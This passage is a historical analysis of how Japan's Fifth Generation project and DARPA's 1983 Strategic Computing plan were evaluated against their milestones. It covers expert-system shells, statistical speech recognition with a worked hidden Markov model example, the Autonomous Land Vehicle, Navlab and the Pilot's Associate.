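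Shapiro (1992), whose own language had led to GHC, thought the applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was superior. He blamed the short time available and, more importantly, the "artificial setup" in which ICOT's people wrote programs for problems that were not their own. He proposed grants for outside research groups that needed such programs for their own work. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, suggested that ICOT try an ordinary application such as a payroll package, where rules would make the software easy to adapt to each customer.

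### The 1992 evaluations

Most of these judgments come from a workshop that ICOT held in Tokyo in June 1992. The guest list leaned toward supporters of the project. *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* states that the organizers hoped to hear from leading overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" it. Shapiro described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" one after another praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. He added that as far as he knew nobody had coordinated the speeches, so perhaps the opinions were sensible. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, declared a vested interest as an originator of committed-choice languages, and Bibel admitted that his judgment might look biased.

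The reviewers' praise therefore deserves more skepticism than their criticisms, because they were criticizing work in their own field in front of the people who funded it.

Bibel, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, distinguished four ways to judge the project. An accountant would check it against the 1981 report item by item. Bibel considered this meaningless for basic research, but believed that ICOT had met "all its core milestone targets" and had good reasons for dropping some less central topics. A journalist would compare the results with public expectations, which Bibel thought were exaggerated, partly because the public had mistaken a vision in the first report for the final targets. An economist would have to call the project "a total failure" for the moment, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel preferred to ask, as a scientist would, how the world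 differed from one without the project, and on that basis he judged it an outstanding success.

Haridi and Sundstrom, of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, congratulated ICOT on delivering nearly everything it had promised, on time, but called the project unfinished. They objected to the fixed ten-year plan. They thought the real advances came in the initial and intermediate stages, and that ICOT spent the last four years mostly building prototypes of what it had already worked out. From 1985 on, industry had moved from dedicated to general-purpose hardware, and ICOT had not been flexible enough to follow. They also regretted that most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, which kept other researchers from using it and reporting problems.

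Warren thought that ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems, and too little into the knowledge processing central to the original idea. He still considered the project a success overall, though he granted that the first announcement had raised expectations the project "could never have satisfied". Gallaire, who had directed a European laboratory with similar aims, wrote that the project's scientific success was "not to be disputed". He found the support of Japanese manufacturers lacking, but expected them to draw on the skills of ICOT's staff once they needed designers for parallel machines. *Report on FGCS Project* leaves open who was to blame for the lack of support. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the plan itself, because it had gathered the best information in the world and distributed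 it to Japanese industry.

ICOT followed its plan less rigidly than some of these comments suggest. It replaced its main programming language in the third year, and its managers worked out the details of each stage at the end of the previous one. Its commitment to logic, special hardware and the LIPS targets did not change.

Feigenbaum and Shrobe, who were outside this circle, judged the project more harshly. They agreed that the speed was in the planned range and that KL1 was an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But the applications existed only as demonstrations, and the manufacturers had become disenchanted because they had seen no stream of programs that their customers found effective and had to work in a language outside the mainstream.

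### Fuchi's remark and Ueda's defense

On 5 June 1992, in the same week as the workshop, the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. It described a $400 million effort that was "fizzling to a close" without having met many of its goals or given the computer industry technology it wanted. Fuchi told the paper that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

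Readers have often taken this sentence as a confession. In context, Fuchi was describing the critics' objections to the project, and the sentence leaves it unclear how far he agreed with them. His account is compatible with Bibel's report, dated one day earlier, because the two concern different promises. ICOT had reached its speed target but had not produced machines that converse and translate.

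MITI released the software for anyone to use and ended the main project in March 1993. A two-year follow-on then moved KL1 to ordinary computers, mainly through KLIC, a program that translates KL1 into the common language C. Nearly every reviewer had asked for this step. By 1997 ICOT had closed, and its successor, AITEC (1997), was still circulating news of the technology.

Ueda defended the project in his 2018 lecture. The organizer who invited him, born in 1981, had written that he always thought the project was a great failure until he heard Ueda speak. Ueda argued that a large project has academic, economic, social and human results, among others, and that nobody can combine these into one score. Comparing the project with an alternative is almost impossible, because nobody ran the alternative. He thought that even after 25 years it was too early to judge the project's ideas academically.

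The point about many kinds of results is fair. The argument about time is weaker, because it could be used to defend any forecast indefinitely, and the 1981 plans had dates. Ueda also had an obvious stake in the outcome, since he designed GHC.

Ueda's more useful evidence is his list of what came out of the work. GHC and its relatives led to concurrent constraint programming, a general theory of processes that communicate by adding to and querying a shared store of facts. They also led to Constraint Handling Rules, a language for writing constraint solvers, and to several languages for high-performance computing, including, by Ueda's account, IBM's X10. Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory wrote to him that Swift, a language for parallel computing that his group still used, was "really CLP in another guise", meaning concurrent logic programming. When Ueda revived KLIC in 2016, he found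 that one modern processor core ran its programs ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years before. More recently, *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) presents a concurrent logic language for AI and cites the Concurrent Prolog papers of the 1980s.

One lesson Ueda now draws is that language designers should treat concurrency and search as separate concerns. The planners of 1981 had hoped that a single logical language would supply both.

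### Which layer failed

The project did not achieve its public vision by the dates it had set. Bibel's defense that the public mistook a vision for the targets is only partly convincing, because the chairman of the main committee made the most sweeping statement. ICOT's managers deserve some credit for cutting back the speech and translation work in 1984 and telling a newspaper about it. But a forecast should be judged by what the forecasters promised when they asked for funding.

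The project nearly met its technical goal as a target for a machine, though it fell short of a thousand processors in one system, but the goal failed as a forecast about method. Shapiro wrote in 1992 that believers had expected logic programming to be proven superior beyond doubt by then, with commercial applications well on their way. Neither had happened. The language that met the speed target had also given up automatic search, which was a large part of what had attracted people to Prolog. Ueda is right that nobody ran a controlled comparison, but the Japanese manufacturers, who knew the technology better than anyone else outside ICOT, did not adopt it.

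ICOT met its speed milestones, but anyone who relied on them would have misjudged the project. In March 1988 it was a year ahead of the milestone schedule and had reached two and a half times the target speed. By then the early work on natural language no longer fitted the new programming language, and the industry had been moving toward general-purpose machines for three years. The LIPS figures did not reflect either change because they measured only how fast the machines ran logic programs.

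## The Strategic Computing plan of 1983 and its technology milestones

DARPA issued its plan for Strategic Computing on 28 October 1983, the year after ICOT opened in Tokyo. Its planners started from three military uses: a vehicle that drives itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a carrier battle group. They then worked out what computers would have to do to make these possible, whereas Japan's planners had started from a technique, logic programming, and looked for uses.

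### A pyramid of requirements

The planners drew the program as a pyramid, with the goals of national security and economic strength at the top and the three applications beneath them. The next layer was what they called intelligent functions, mainly vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Computer architectures came next, then microelectronics, and the base was an infrastructure of networks, chip-making services and research computers. Each layer set requirements for the one below it, which the planners called "pull".

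The planned vehicle illustrates the reasoning behind the milestones. It was to cross up to 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, the planners estimated that navigation would take an expert system of about 6,500 rules, firing 7,000 of them a second. One firing could use tens of thousands of machine instructions, so the rules alone would require at least 70 million instructions a second. Vision would require another 10 to 100 billion, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. The whole computer installation had to fit into 15 cubic feet or less and run on under a kilowatt. The vehicle therefore required better vision and bigger expert systems, which required parallel machines, which in turn required denser chips.

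Engineers can work out what a vehicle would need this way, but not whether anyone can build it. The planners knew that laboratory programs might behave differently at full size, and chose demanding applications partly to test the technology at a realistic scale. They also described their timelines as open, expecting to add new technologies and even swap applications. In *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985), the AI researcher Mark Stefik judged the plan "flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound".

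The plan's executive summary puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, though a later page gives $500 million. The budget table lists $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and leaves the other two years open. Two more years at $150 million would bring the total to $595 million, so the planners probably meant $600 million. Of the $295 million in the table, $159 million was for the technology base, $79 million for infrastructure and only $48 million for the applications. The planners checked the total against an estimate of the staff needed, which was about ten new technical communities and five to ten application teams, each with at least 100 professionals working for eight to ten years.

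### Why the planners favored expert systems

The planners thought expert systems had made perhaps "the most stunning advances" in the field. They defined the technique broadly, as turning "any process that people use to reason, plan, or make decisions" into computer rules. They wrote that the methods for mechanizing expert knowledge, and even common sense, had "solidified".

The plan's main argument was about flexibility, which it illustrated with a story from a then-recent conflict. One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any maneuver. The other side owned the same radar and found a way around it. Four aircraft approached in a tight group and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar tracked the midpoint of the group, jittering, until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could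 program it into the radar. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days even as a crash program.

This is the background to the passage about "black boxes". The planners wrote that an expert system could "explain" its reasoning, and that it would be easier to adapt to cases like the radar because people could quickly change its knowledge base.

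The story supports only one of the two advantages, that rules can be edited in the field. If the radar had run on rules, the army might have avoided the flight home, because someone on the spot could have typed in a new rule. The soldiers would still have had to notice the trick and work out the remedy, and reading a printout of the rules would not have shown them that a maneuver was missing. Editing was also harder than it sounds. MYCIN's builders had found that changes to a rule base could conflict in ways that only an expert would catch, and MYCIN was far smaller than the systems in the plan.

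### The dated objectives

The planners set objectives for each function by fiscal year. For expert systems, the main text gives a size and a speed instead of a list of years.

| Function | Fiscal year | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1986 | 100 words, one known speaker, severe noise, moderate stress |
| Speech | 1988 | Sentences from 1,000 words, moderate limits on grammar, adapting to the speaker, low noise and stress |
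| Speech | 1989 | Connected speech from 200 words, any speaker, strict grammar, severe noise, high stress |
| Speech | 1992 | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar, moderate noise, low stress |
| Natural language | 1986 | Interfaces with some understanding of commands, data and queries |
| Natural language | 1988 | Understanding paragraph-length intelligence reports on one subject |
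| Natural language | 1990 | A planning assistant that holds a conversation about a task |
| Natural language | 1993 | A system for several users that supports planning and understands streams of text |
| Vision | 1986 | Modeling simple terrain with crude objects |
| Vision | 1988 | Matching landmarks with maps in simple terrain |
| Vision | 1990 | Matching landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, with rich descriptions of objects |
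| Vision | 1992 | Reconnaissance in a changing environment |
| Expert systems | Not given | 30,000 rules, 12,000 a second, at up to five times real time |

Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules on average and fired 50 to 100 a second. The plan called for 15 times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed.

The speech objectives are the easiest to check. Each specifies the vocabulary size, range of speakers, noise and stress, and all but the first also specify the grammar, although none gives an acceptable error rate. The planners wrote of custom hardware for template matching (comparing a spoken word with stored patterns) and of algorithms based on phonetics. They mentioned neither of the statistical techniques that speech researchers later used, but the dated objectives do not depend on any particular method.

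The plan's milestone of 30,000 rules for expert systems presupposed that those systems would be built from rules.

### The generic expert system

DARPA wanted something more ambitious than a larger rule base. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, describes the goal as a "generic expert system". The phrase is the historians' own, and Saul Amarel, who took over the agency's computing office in 1985, considered it a contradiction in terms because an expert system imitates an expert in a particular field. The planners had written of generic software that did not depend on any one application. The model was EMYCIN, the shell that the Stanford group had made by removing the medical rules from MYCIN. With a good enough shell, a programmer could load in knowledge about aircraft or fleets and start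 work.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, advertised for proposals in February 1984 and received fifty. He chose five research groups to work on separate parts of the problem, such as explanation and reasoning with uncertain information. To build the complete tool, he chose Teknowledge, a young company that Edward Feigenbaum had founded with colleagues, mostly from Stanford. Lynn Conway, one of the program's senior managers, insisted on a second contractor for the same job, so Ohlander added IntelliCorp, a few miles away. Feigenbaum was also involved in IntelliCorp and had suggested that it apply.

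IntelliCorp started in 1980 by selling geneticists access to an expert system for planning experiments. When sales disappointed, it turned to making a general expert-system shell, and in late 1983 it released the Knowledge Engineering Environment, or KEE. DARPA gave it about $1.3 million in 1984 to develop a successor. The very long specification called for a tool that would record the reasons for each conclusion, keep its beliefs consistent when those reasons changed, compare several hypothetical situations, make plans, take in new knowledge and explain itself. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

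Teknowledge received about $1.8 million for its first two years. Its tool, ABE, was supposed to let separately written programs work together. One way to do this is a blackboard, a shared store where each program posts its results and reads the results it can use, so each can be written without knowledge of how the others work. Frederick Hayes-Roth, the company's chief scientist, compared ABE to the neocortex, the thin outer layer of the brain that he saw as organizing the rest.

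Neither company delivered what DARPA had ordered. Roland and Shiman report that ABE arrived late and could not combine the abilities it was meant to. Hayes-Roth concluded that, for the near term, developers would have to work out for themselves how to fit different components together. The choice of language also hurt ABE, which ran in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, while General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted its expert systems in C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend money on translating ABE into C. The navy used ABE to prototype a program for comparing campaign strategies, but Teknowledge could not sell ABE commercially.

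KEE did better, since it was already a product. Later versions could reason about hypothetical situations and justify their results, and both abilities came out of the DARPA work. But the complete tool proved too hard to build. After Richard Fikes, who led the research, left in October 1987, each researcher worked on one part and nobody connected the parts. IntelliCorp ended up selling a version called World KEE to a limited number of customers and earning most of its income by building expert systems to order.

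Expectations fell in the meantime. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Hayes-Roth described the program's goal as rule bases of 10,000 rules or more, a third of the figure in the plan. When he revised the article for the 1992 edition, he made no prediction about speed and wrote that the field lacked a theory of how to enlarge a rule base while keeping its behavior intelligible. The three military applications had to use software that programmers wrote specially for them. These custom systems kept improving, so rules could still be useful when people wrote them for one job, but the program failed to make them work more generally.

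### Schwartz, McCarthy and the limits of rules

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987 and soon told both companies to expect no further support for their tools. He had already explained his doubts in an essay, "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", for that year's edition of the same encyclopedia.

Schwartz argued that a general AI technology would need principles by which a system could organize itself, whatever the subject. Nobody had demonstrated such principles. The work called AI was therefore a collection of separate ideas that programmers had adapted to separate problems, and he referred to "a still mythical AI technology". Expert systems did useful work because their builders had narrowed the task and programmed cleverly. If that is right, success in medicine is weak evidence that the methods will succeed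 in naval planning, and an expert-system shell contains very little of what made the original program good. Schwartz thought researchers might have to build a large number of systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field and the inventor of Lisp, replied to Schwartz in December 1987 with *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. He agreed that MYCIN was limited but disagreed about the reason. He understood Schwartz to blame combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows too fast for any computer. McCarthy thought the main difficulty was that researchers did not yet know how to write down the information that a person in a given situation has and uses, so the concepts in programs like MYCIN were too narrow. He had made this argument in "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense" in 1983, the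 same year DARPA claimed that the methods for mechanizing common sense had solidified.

They also disagreed about the remedy. As McCarthy understood him, Schwartz wanted researchers to pick out sharply defined problems and find exact algorithms for them. McCarthy answered with the example of a chess program that had won the Pennsylvania championship against human players. It relied on brute force, knowledge from chess books, and tricks programmers had discovered, such as first trying a move that has just worked in a similar position. Hardly any of this was a mathematical discovery of the ordinary kind.

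Both diagnoses cast doubt on the 1983 milestones. If the search grows explosively, a machine that fires rules 120 times faster gets only slightly further. If the program lacks the right concepts, a faster machine still reaches the wrong answer. DARPA's planners had identified writing down knowledge as the slowest step, but a large share of Strategic Computing's effort went into speed.

Evidence from people who built these systems tends to support McCarthy. In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Fikes and Garvey (2020) recall that two of MYCIN's builders observed that a program made only of uniform rules cannot distinguish a cause from a definition or a chance association. Fikes and Garvey conclude that if-then rules produced useful results but could not replace an expert's judgment. Fikes had led the work on KEE, so this conclusion went against his own interest. Schwartz's forecast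 that there would be no generic expert system came true, but the outcome of the two contracts is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, because he also decided how long DARPA would keep paying for one.

### How the speech program worked

Speech recognition had looked like the weaker prospect, and DARPA had withdrawn all support for it in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. Opinion changed at the end of the 1970s, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT found that speech sounds were much easier to analyze than people had thought. Under Strategic Computing, Texas Instruments combined the results of research on speech in noisy places for the pilot's assistant, and Carnegie Mellon combined the results of research on continuous speech for battle management.

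DARPA's researchers used hidden Markov models to estimate how well a stretch of sound matched a word, together with n-gram statistics to estimate how likely the word was in its context. They described English with 48 phones, or individual speech sounds, plus silence.

A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states, one for each phone, that give off sounds with certain probabilities. A listener hears only the sounds, so the states are hidden. Suppose a pilot says "turn right", and the recognizer cuts the sound after "turn" into four short slices: an r-like sound, a vowel, another vowel, and a burst of air. The model for "right" has the states R, AY and T. The model for "rice" has R, AY and S. The numbers here are invented:

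| State | r-like sound | vowel | burst | hiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| AY | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

At each new slice the model either stays in its state or moves to the next one, with probability 0.5 for each. Three phones can cover four slices in three ways:

1. R, R, AY, T gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1296.
2. R, AY, AY, T gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.5832.
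3. R, AY, T, T gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0648.

These add up to 0.7776. Each way also involves three choices between staying and moving, which multiplies the total by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The model for "right" produces these four sounds with probability 0.0972. The same calculation for "rice" gives 0.0108, one-ninth as much, because S rarely produces a burst.

"Write" fits exactly as well as "right", since the phones are the same. Here the recognizer needs the context, which Roland and Shiman illustrate with this same pair of words. The simplest n-gram is a bigram, a count of how often one word follows another. Suppose that in a collection of transcribed speech "turn" occurs 200 times, and that "right" follows it 80 times while "write" and "rice" follow it once each. By Bayes' rule, the recognizer multiplies the two estimates:

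| Word | Fit to the sound | Chance of following "turn" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.0972 | 80/200 = 0.4 | 0.0389 |
| write | 0.0972 | 1/200 = 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| rice | 0.0108 | 1/200 = 0.005 | 0.00005 |

"Right" wins by a factor of 80 over "write", although the program has no idea what turning or writing is.

A training procedure sets the probabilities, such as a 0.9 probability that T produces a burst, so nobody has to work them out with a specialist. It starts with rough values and adjusts them until the models make a collection of recordings as probable as possible. With recordings of more people, the same procedure produces a model that works for more speakers. This removes most of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck for speech, but people still have to choose the phones and list how each word is pronounced.

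Throughout the program, the final goal for speech recognition was to handle a 10,000-word vocabulary in continuous speech from any speaker, in natural grammar, with moderate noise and low stress. Systems that did this were running by the end of Strategic Computing, and engineers were building them into military applications and developing them for commercial use. Roland and Shiman write that the results exceeded the plan's numerical targets. The goal they describe was for a command center. Recognizing a pilot's words in a noisy cockpit, under the stress of combat, was a harder problem, though it needed a much smaller vocabulary.

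### Natural language and vision

Natural language did well too. The task was to turn English into something a computer could act on. If an admiral asked how far the battle group could sail at twenty knots on its current fuel, for instance, the program had to turn the question into database operations and then turn the result back into English. New York University and Systems Development Corporation combined the work on understanding text, while the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman and the Information Sciences Institute in California combined the work on answering questions.

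According to Roland and Shiman, the systems exceeded the plan's milestones for error rate and vocabulary size, which DARPA could measure. The parts that explained the systems' reasoning and took in new knowledge had to be custom-built because no generic expert system was available to supply them. The plan had set measurable targets of a 15,000-word vocabulary and at least 95 percent accuracy in retrieving information from text. Its objective for 1993, "substantive understanding of streams of textual information", had no such measure, so nobody can say with confidence whether a system met it.

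Progress in computer vision was disappointing. David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) had raised hopes by setting out how a program might build up a description of a scene from cues such as shading, texture and edges. By mid-1986 DARPA was funding thirteen vision projects. A revised plan in 1987 dropped two goals: reconnaissance in a changing environment, and three-dimensional vision running at a trillion instructions a second by 1992.

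The planners had blamed slow progress in vision on a lack of computing power. Faster machines later helped vision less than any other part of AI in the program. The computers could take in the images, but researchers had no algorithms that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person does. The original plan had also specified methods, tying progress in vision to better "high-level modeling" and to "knowledge-based recognition techniques", in which people give the software descriptions of the objects it will meet. Vision was thus another area where the program relied on people to write down what they knew. It is a less clear case than expert systems, because vision researchers were also waiting for parallel machines and expert systems that other contractors had not yet delivered.

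### Was it the method?

Within one decade, the same agency tried hand-written rules on some problems and statistics on speech, and only the statistics succeeded. The method may not be the only reason, because the problems also differed in other ways, several of which favored speech.

Any listener can check a speech recognizer's output. If a pilot says "turn right" and the machine prints "turn write", everyone agrees that it got one of the two words wrong. Advice to an admiral has no comparable check, because experts may disagree and the outcome also depends on the enemy. In a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alic argued that there are few metrics for judging a program with such mixed aims, and that it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. That seems fair for the program as a whole, but speech recognition had an advantage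 over expert systems, whose milestones counted rules, because its accuracy could be measured.

DARPA built on this advantage in the second half of the 1980s. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes the "common task" method, in which the agency defined a task with a formal score and shared training data, and research groups competed openly on it. Officials can then compare approaches by their scores instead of guessing which is best. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne) describes the agency's work in both fields as emphasizing "objective performance evaluation". In its preview of a history by Liberman and Wayne, AAAI, the field's professional association, credits the advances in language technology to this method, together with clear targets, steady funding, larger data sets, faster computers and better machine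 learning. Wayne managed the program, so he had reason to think well of its management, but the list is plausible, and statistics is only one item on it.

John Prange of the National Security Agency worried in 1992 that too many of the speech groups were working on variations of hidden Markov models, and that the evaluations might be steering research toward whatever was easy to measure.

Speech recognition was also the easier task for reasons unrelated to scoring. A speech recognizer chooses from a fixed list of words made from 49 units and does not have to understand them. The expert-system contractors had to build a tool that would work in any field and could plan, learn and explain itself. DARPA gave that job to two start-up companies, but for speech it relied on large teams from established laboratories. A fairer comparison of rules and statistics would have applied both to the same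 task.

Natural language work also does not fit the simple contrast. It exceeded its numerical targets, which Roland and Shiman credit to greater computing power and ideas from linguistics. They do not describe a switch to statistics like the one in speech.

A statistical method can replace the slowest part of building an expert system, which is getting rules from experts, but only where someone can collect examples. Recordings of speech with transcripts were cheap to make. Nobody had thousands of records of naval battles marked with the best decision at each moment, so a statistical battle manager would have had almost no data to learn from. In 1983 a planner who wanted a battle manager had little choice but to ask experts for rules. The mistake was to assume that this would work with 30,000 rules because it had worked with a few hundred.

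Expert systems moved some way toward statistics. The early systems handled uncertainty with improvised weights like MYCIN's. Fikes and Garvey report that these weights gave inadequate and anomalous results in important situations, and that researchers gradually replaced them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each link between, say, a disease and a symptom has a probability. People still drew many of the links by hand, but the numbers now followed the laws of probability, and a program could learn them from data where data existed.

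The speech systems also could not explain their output, the ability that had attracted the planners to expert systems. A pilot could not type WHY and get a reason in English, because the output came from probabilities that no one had written down. This hardly mattered for dictating a command, since the pilot could see at once whether the machine had the right words. An admiral cannot check a recommended battle plan this way before acting on it, so the planners were right to want an explanation for that task, even though the rules they hoped would provide one did not scale.

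## The land vehicle, the pilot's aid and the planning tools

DARPA included the three military applications in Strategic Computing partly because Congress and the press could follow them more easily than the rest of the program. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office in 1983, wanted to fund research broadly and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Washington would pay for that. According to a Good Science Project essay on the three projects, Cooper centered the pitch on the applications and hoped they would also steer the research. Kahn thought it foolish to promise particular machines when the research was so uncertain.

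### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Kahn had first suggested an underwater vehicle, which would meet few obstacles and need only simple controls. The navy was already doing secret research of that kind, so he reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the army. Clint Kelly, the engineer who managed the applications, wanted it to have legs until colleagues persuaded him that they would add engineering problems and bring little benefit.

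The 50-kilometer trip in DARPA's plan was a reconnaissance mission. The vehicle would plan its route from a digital map, change the route when its sensors found an obstacle, work out its position from landmarks, and identify targets when it arrived. The plan called for speeds of up to 60 kilometers an hour and, for navigation alone, 6,500 rules firing at 7,000 a second.

The plan's two estimates of the computing needed for vision differ by a factor of 10 to 100. The section on the vehicle gives 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and the section on vision gives a trillion. The trillion was for the project's "long-range objectives", which may explain some of the difference, but the lower range already covered recognizing roads, obstacles and landmarks at 60 kilometers an hour. Both were extrapolations from laboratory programs like the corridor cart's, which needed 15 minutes of computing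 per meter. A vehicle at 60 kilometers an hour covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so running the cart's methods at that speed would take a computer 15,000 times as fast. Nobody knew how much more computing trees, ditches and moving objects would require.

To set the vehicle program's schedule, Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, the manager of AI research, asked veteran vision researchers what was realistic. Kelly thought their answers far too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they all compromised on a schedule that Kelly found too easy and the researchers found too hard. The program's dates were therefore more ambitious than the experts' own forecasts.

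In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract for the land vehicle. The vehicle was a fiberglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long, with a video camera at the front. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software, which found the edges of the road in the camera image and calculated a line of points down the middle. Another program compared these points with earlier ones and plotted a path, and a third steered along it. The computers were so slow that the vehicle drove past the stretch of road they had processed, and the software had to estimate part of the path. If the vision software failed, the path program filled in a stretch of road from stored data.

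| Demonstration | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | One kilometer of mostly straight paved road, at least 75 percent of it by vision | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds (3.5 km/h), 870 of them by vision |
| November 1985 | Straight road at up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, a T-junction and the return trip, all by vision | Passed, though the vehicle often drove erratically |
| Summer 1987 | Cross-country driving with planning software from Hughes | The first autonomous vehicle to drive cross-country on a route it had chosen itself |
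| November 1987 | Road driving at a top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 10, with obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14; steered around trash cans at up to 8 |

DARPA claimed that the land vehicle was already 100 times faster on its first run than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Its average speed on a road rose fourfold in two and a half years, but its best top speed was only a third of the planned figure. The summer run of 1987 came closest to what the planners had described, because the vehicle used a digital map and its sensors to find a way around gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes.

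### How the demonstrations crowded out research

Following a road was much harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin Marietta had expected. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement, and the software mistook the dirt for the shoulder. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and the low fall sun glittering on polished pebbles in the tarmac also caused errors, so a program that worked one day could fail the next.

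Maryland went through four road-following programs. The "vanishing point" program worked in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes calculated that the pavement folded back under itself. The "flat-earth" program was fast but worked only on flat ground. "Hill-and-dale" could handle slopes but not curves, and "zero-bank" could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Each program relied on an assumption about roads that a person had written into it, and failed where that assumption was false. Sudden failure on cases slightly outside those a system was built for is called brittleness.

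Martin Marietta had little time to look for anything better. DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration six months ahead of the original schedule, and in December it added a yearly preview. Kelly invited the press to watch. A public failure would have hurt the whole program, so the engineers bought proven components and wrote software for the next test. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program was so specialized that it worked only on roads, and the company could not test it in a parking lot.

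The vehicle was also supposed to be a test bed for vision researchers, but they rarely had access to it. In the two months before one demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests. Martin Marietta's computers near Denver did not run Unix, the usual operating system in universities, and had no connection to the ARPANET, DARPA's research network. A researcher from Pittsburgh who wanted to try an idea had to travel to Colorado and rewrite the software there.

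The order of the contracts made this worse. DARPA hired the vehicle's builder before most of the vision researchers whose work the vehicle would use, so at first the application could not pull their research along. MIT, for example, did not receive its contract until August 1985, three months after the first demonstration.

The demonstrations taught the engineers, above all, that laboratory software would not work outdoors. By 1987 Martin Marietta had also become eager for help, and Carnegie Mellon University was sending it path-planning and obstacle-detection software. On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful run with the trash cans, a panel of officials and researchers came to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called the program "too much demo-driven" and complained that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques. Kanade was not neutral,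 since his university ran a rival vehicle, but the history of the flat-earth program supports his criticism.

DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed. Few wanted it, and many of those who did mainly wanted to collect images to take home. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle and had never paid for this one. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

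### Navlab

Ohlander had worried from the start that the big vehicle would be too busy to serve research, and he wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. In 1985 he backed Carnegie Mellon's proposal to convert a Chevrolet van into a moving laboratory called Navlab. Kelly resisted, fearing that it would take money and attention from his own vehicle. The van carried its own power, computers and sensors, and graduate students rode on board. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second.

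Thorpe's group could risk failure with Navlab because no reporters were watching. The group's earlier robots had mistaken tree trunks for roads in a Pittsburgh park, and the researchers had resorted to marking the path with masking tape. By November 1986 the Navlab van was following the park's roads in front of DARPA officials. The work continued after the Autonomous Land Vehicle ended, and the group deliberately chose to work in bad light and on rough ground.

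Navlab-II, based on an army truck, reached 62 miles an hour (about 100 kilometers an hour) on the highway in the 1990s. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. Such a network learned to steer from camera images paired with a human driver's steering, so nobody had to specify what a road looks like. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers still believed that no single perception system could handle every road. Learning made that limitation less serious, because a new kind of road required more driving examples instead of another program like the four from Maryland.

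### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was meant to be a software crew member. DARPA's planners imagined that it would detect the early signs of a malfunction, learn an individual pilot's preferences, and adjust the controls if a wing was damaged. Monitoring the basic flight systems alone could take several thousand rules, running perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. The planners also proposed a sensible test, comparing pilots' performance with and without the associate on instrumented combat ranges.

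The plan was vague about how any of this would work, so DARPA commissioned studies, which divided the job among five cooperating expert systems:

- one to plan the mission
- one to monitor the state of the aircraft
- one to assess the situation outside
- one to suggest tactics
- one to communicate with the pilot

The air force wanted the system and supervised most of the work from its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. In February 1986 Lockheed won $13.2 million to lead one team and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to lead another. Both companies paid half the costs themselves, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

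In March 1988 Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The 30-minute flight took 180 minutes to compute, so the system ran at one-sixth of the necessary speed. This caused little concern, because the software was not running on the fastest machines available and the planners expected parallel computers to close the gap. McDonnell's team did poorly in the same round of demonstrations.

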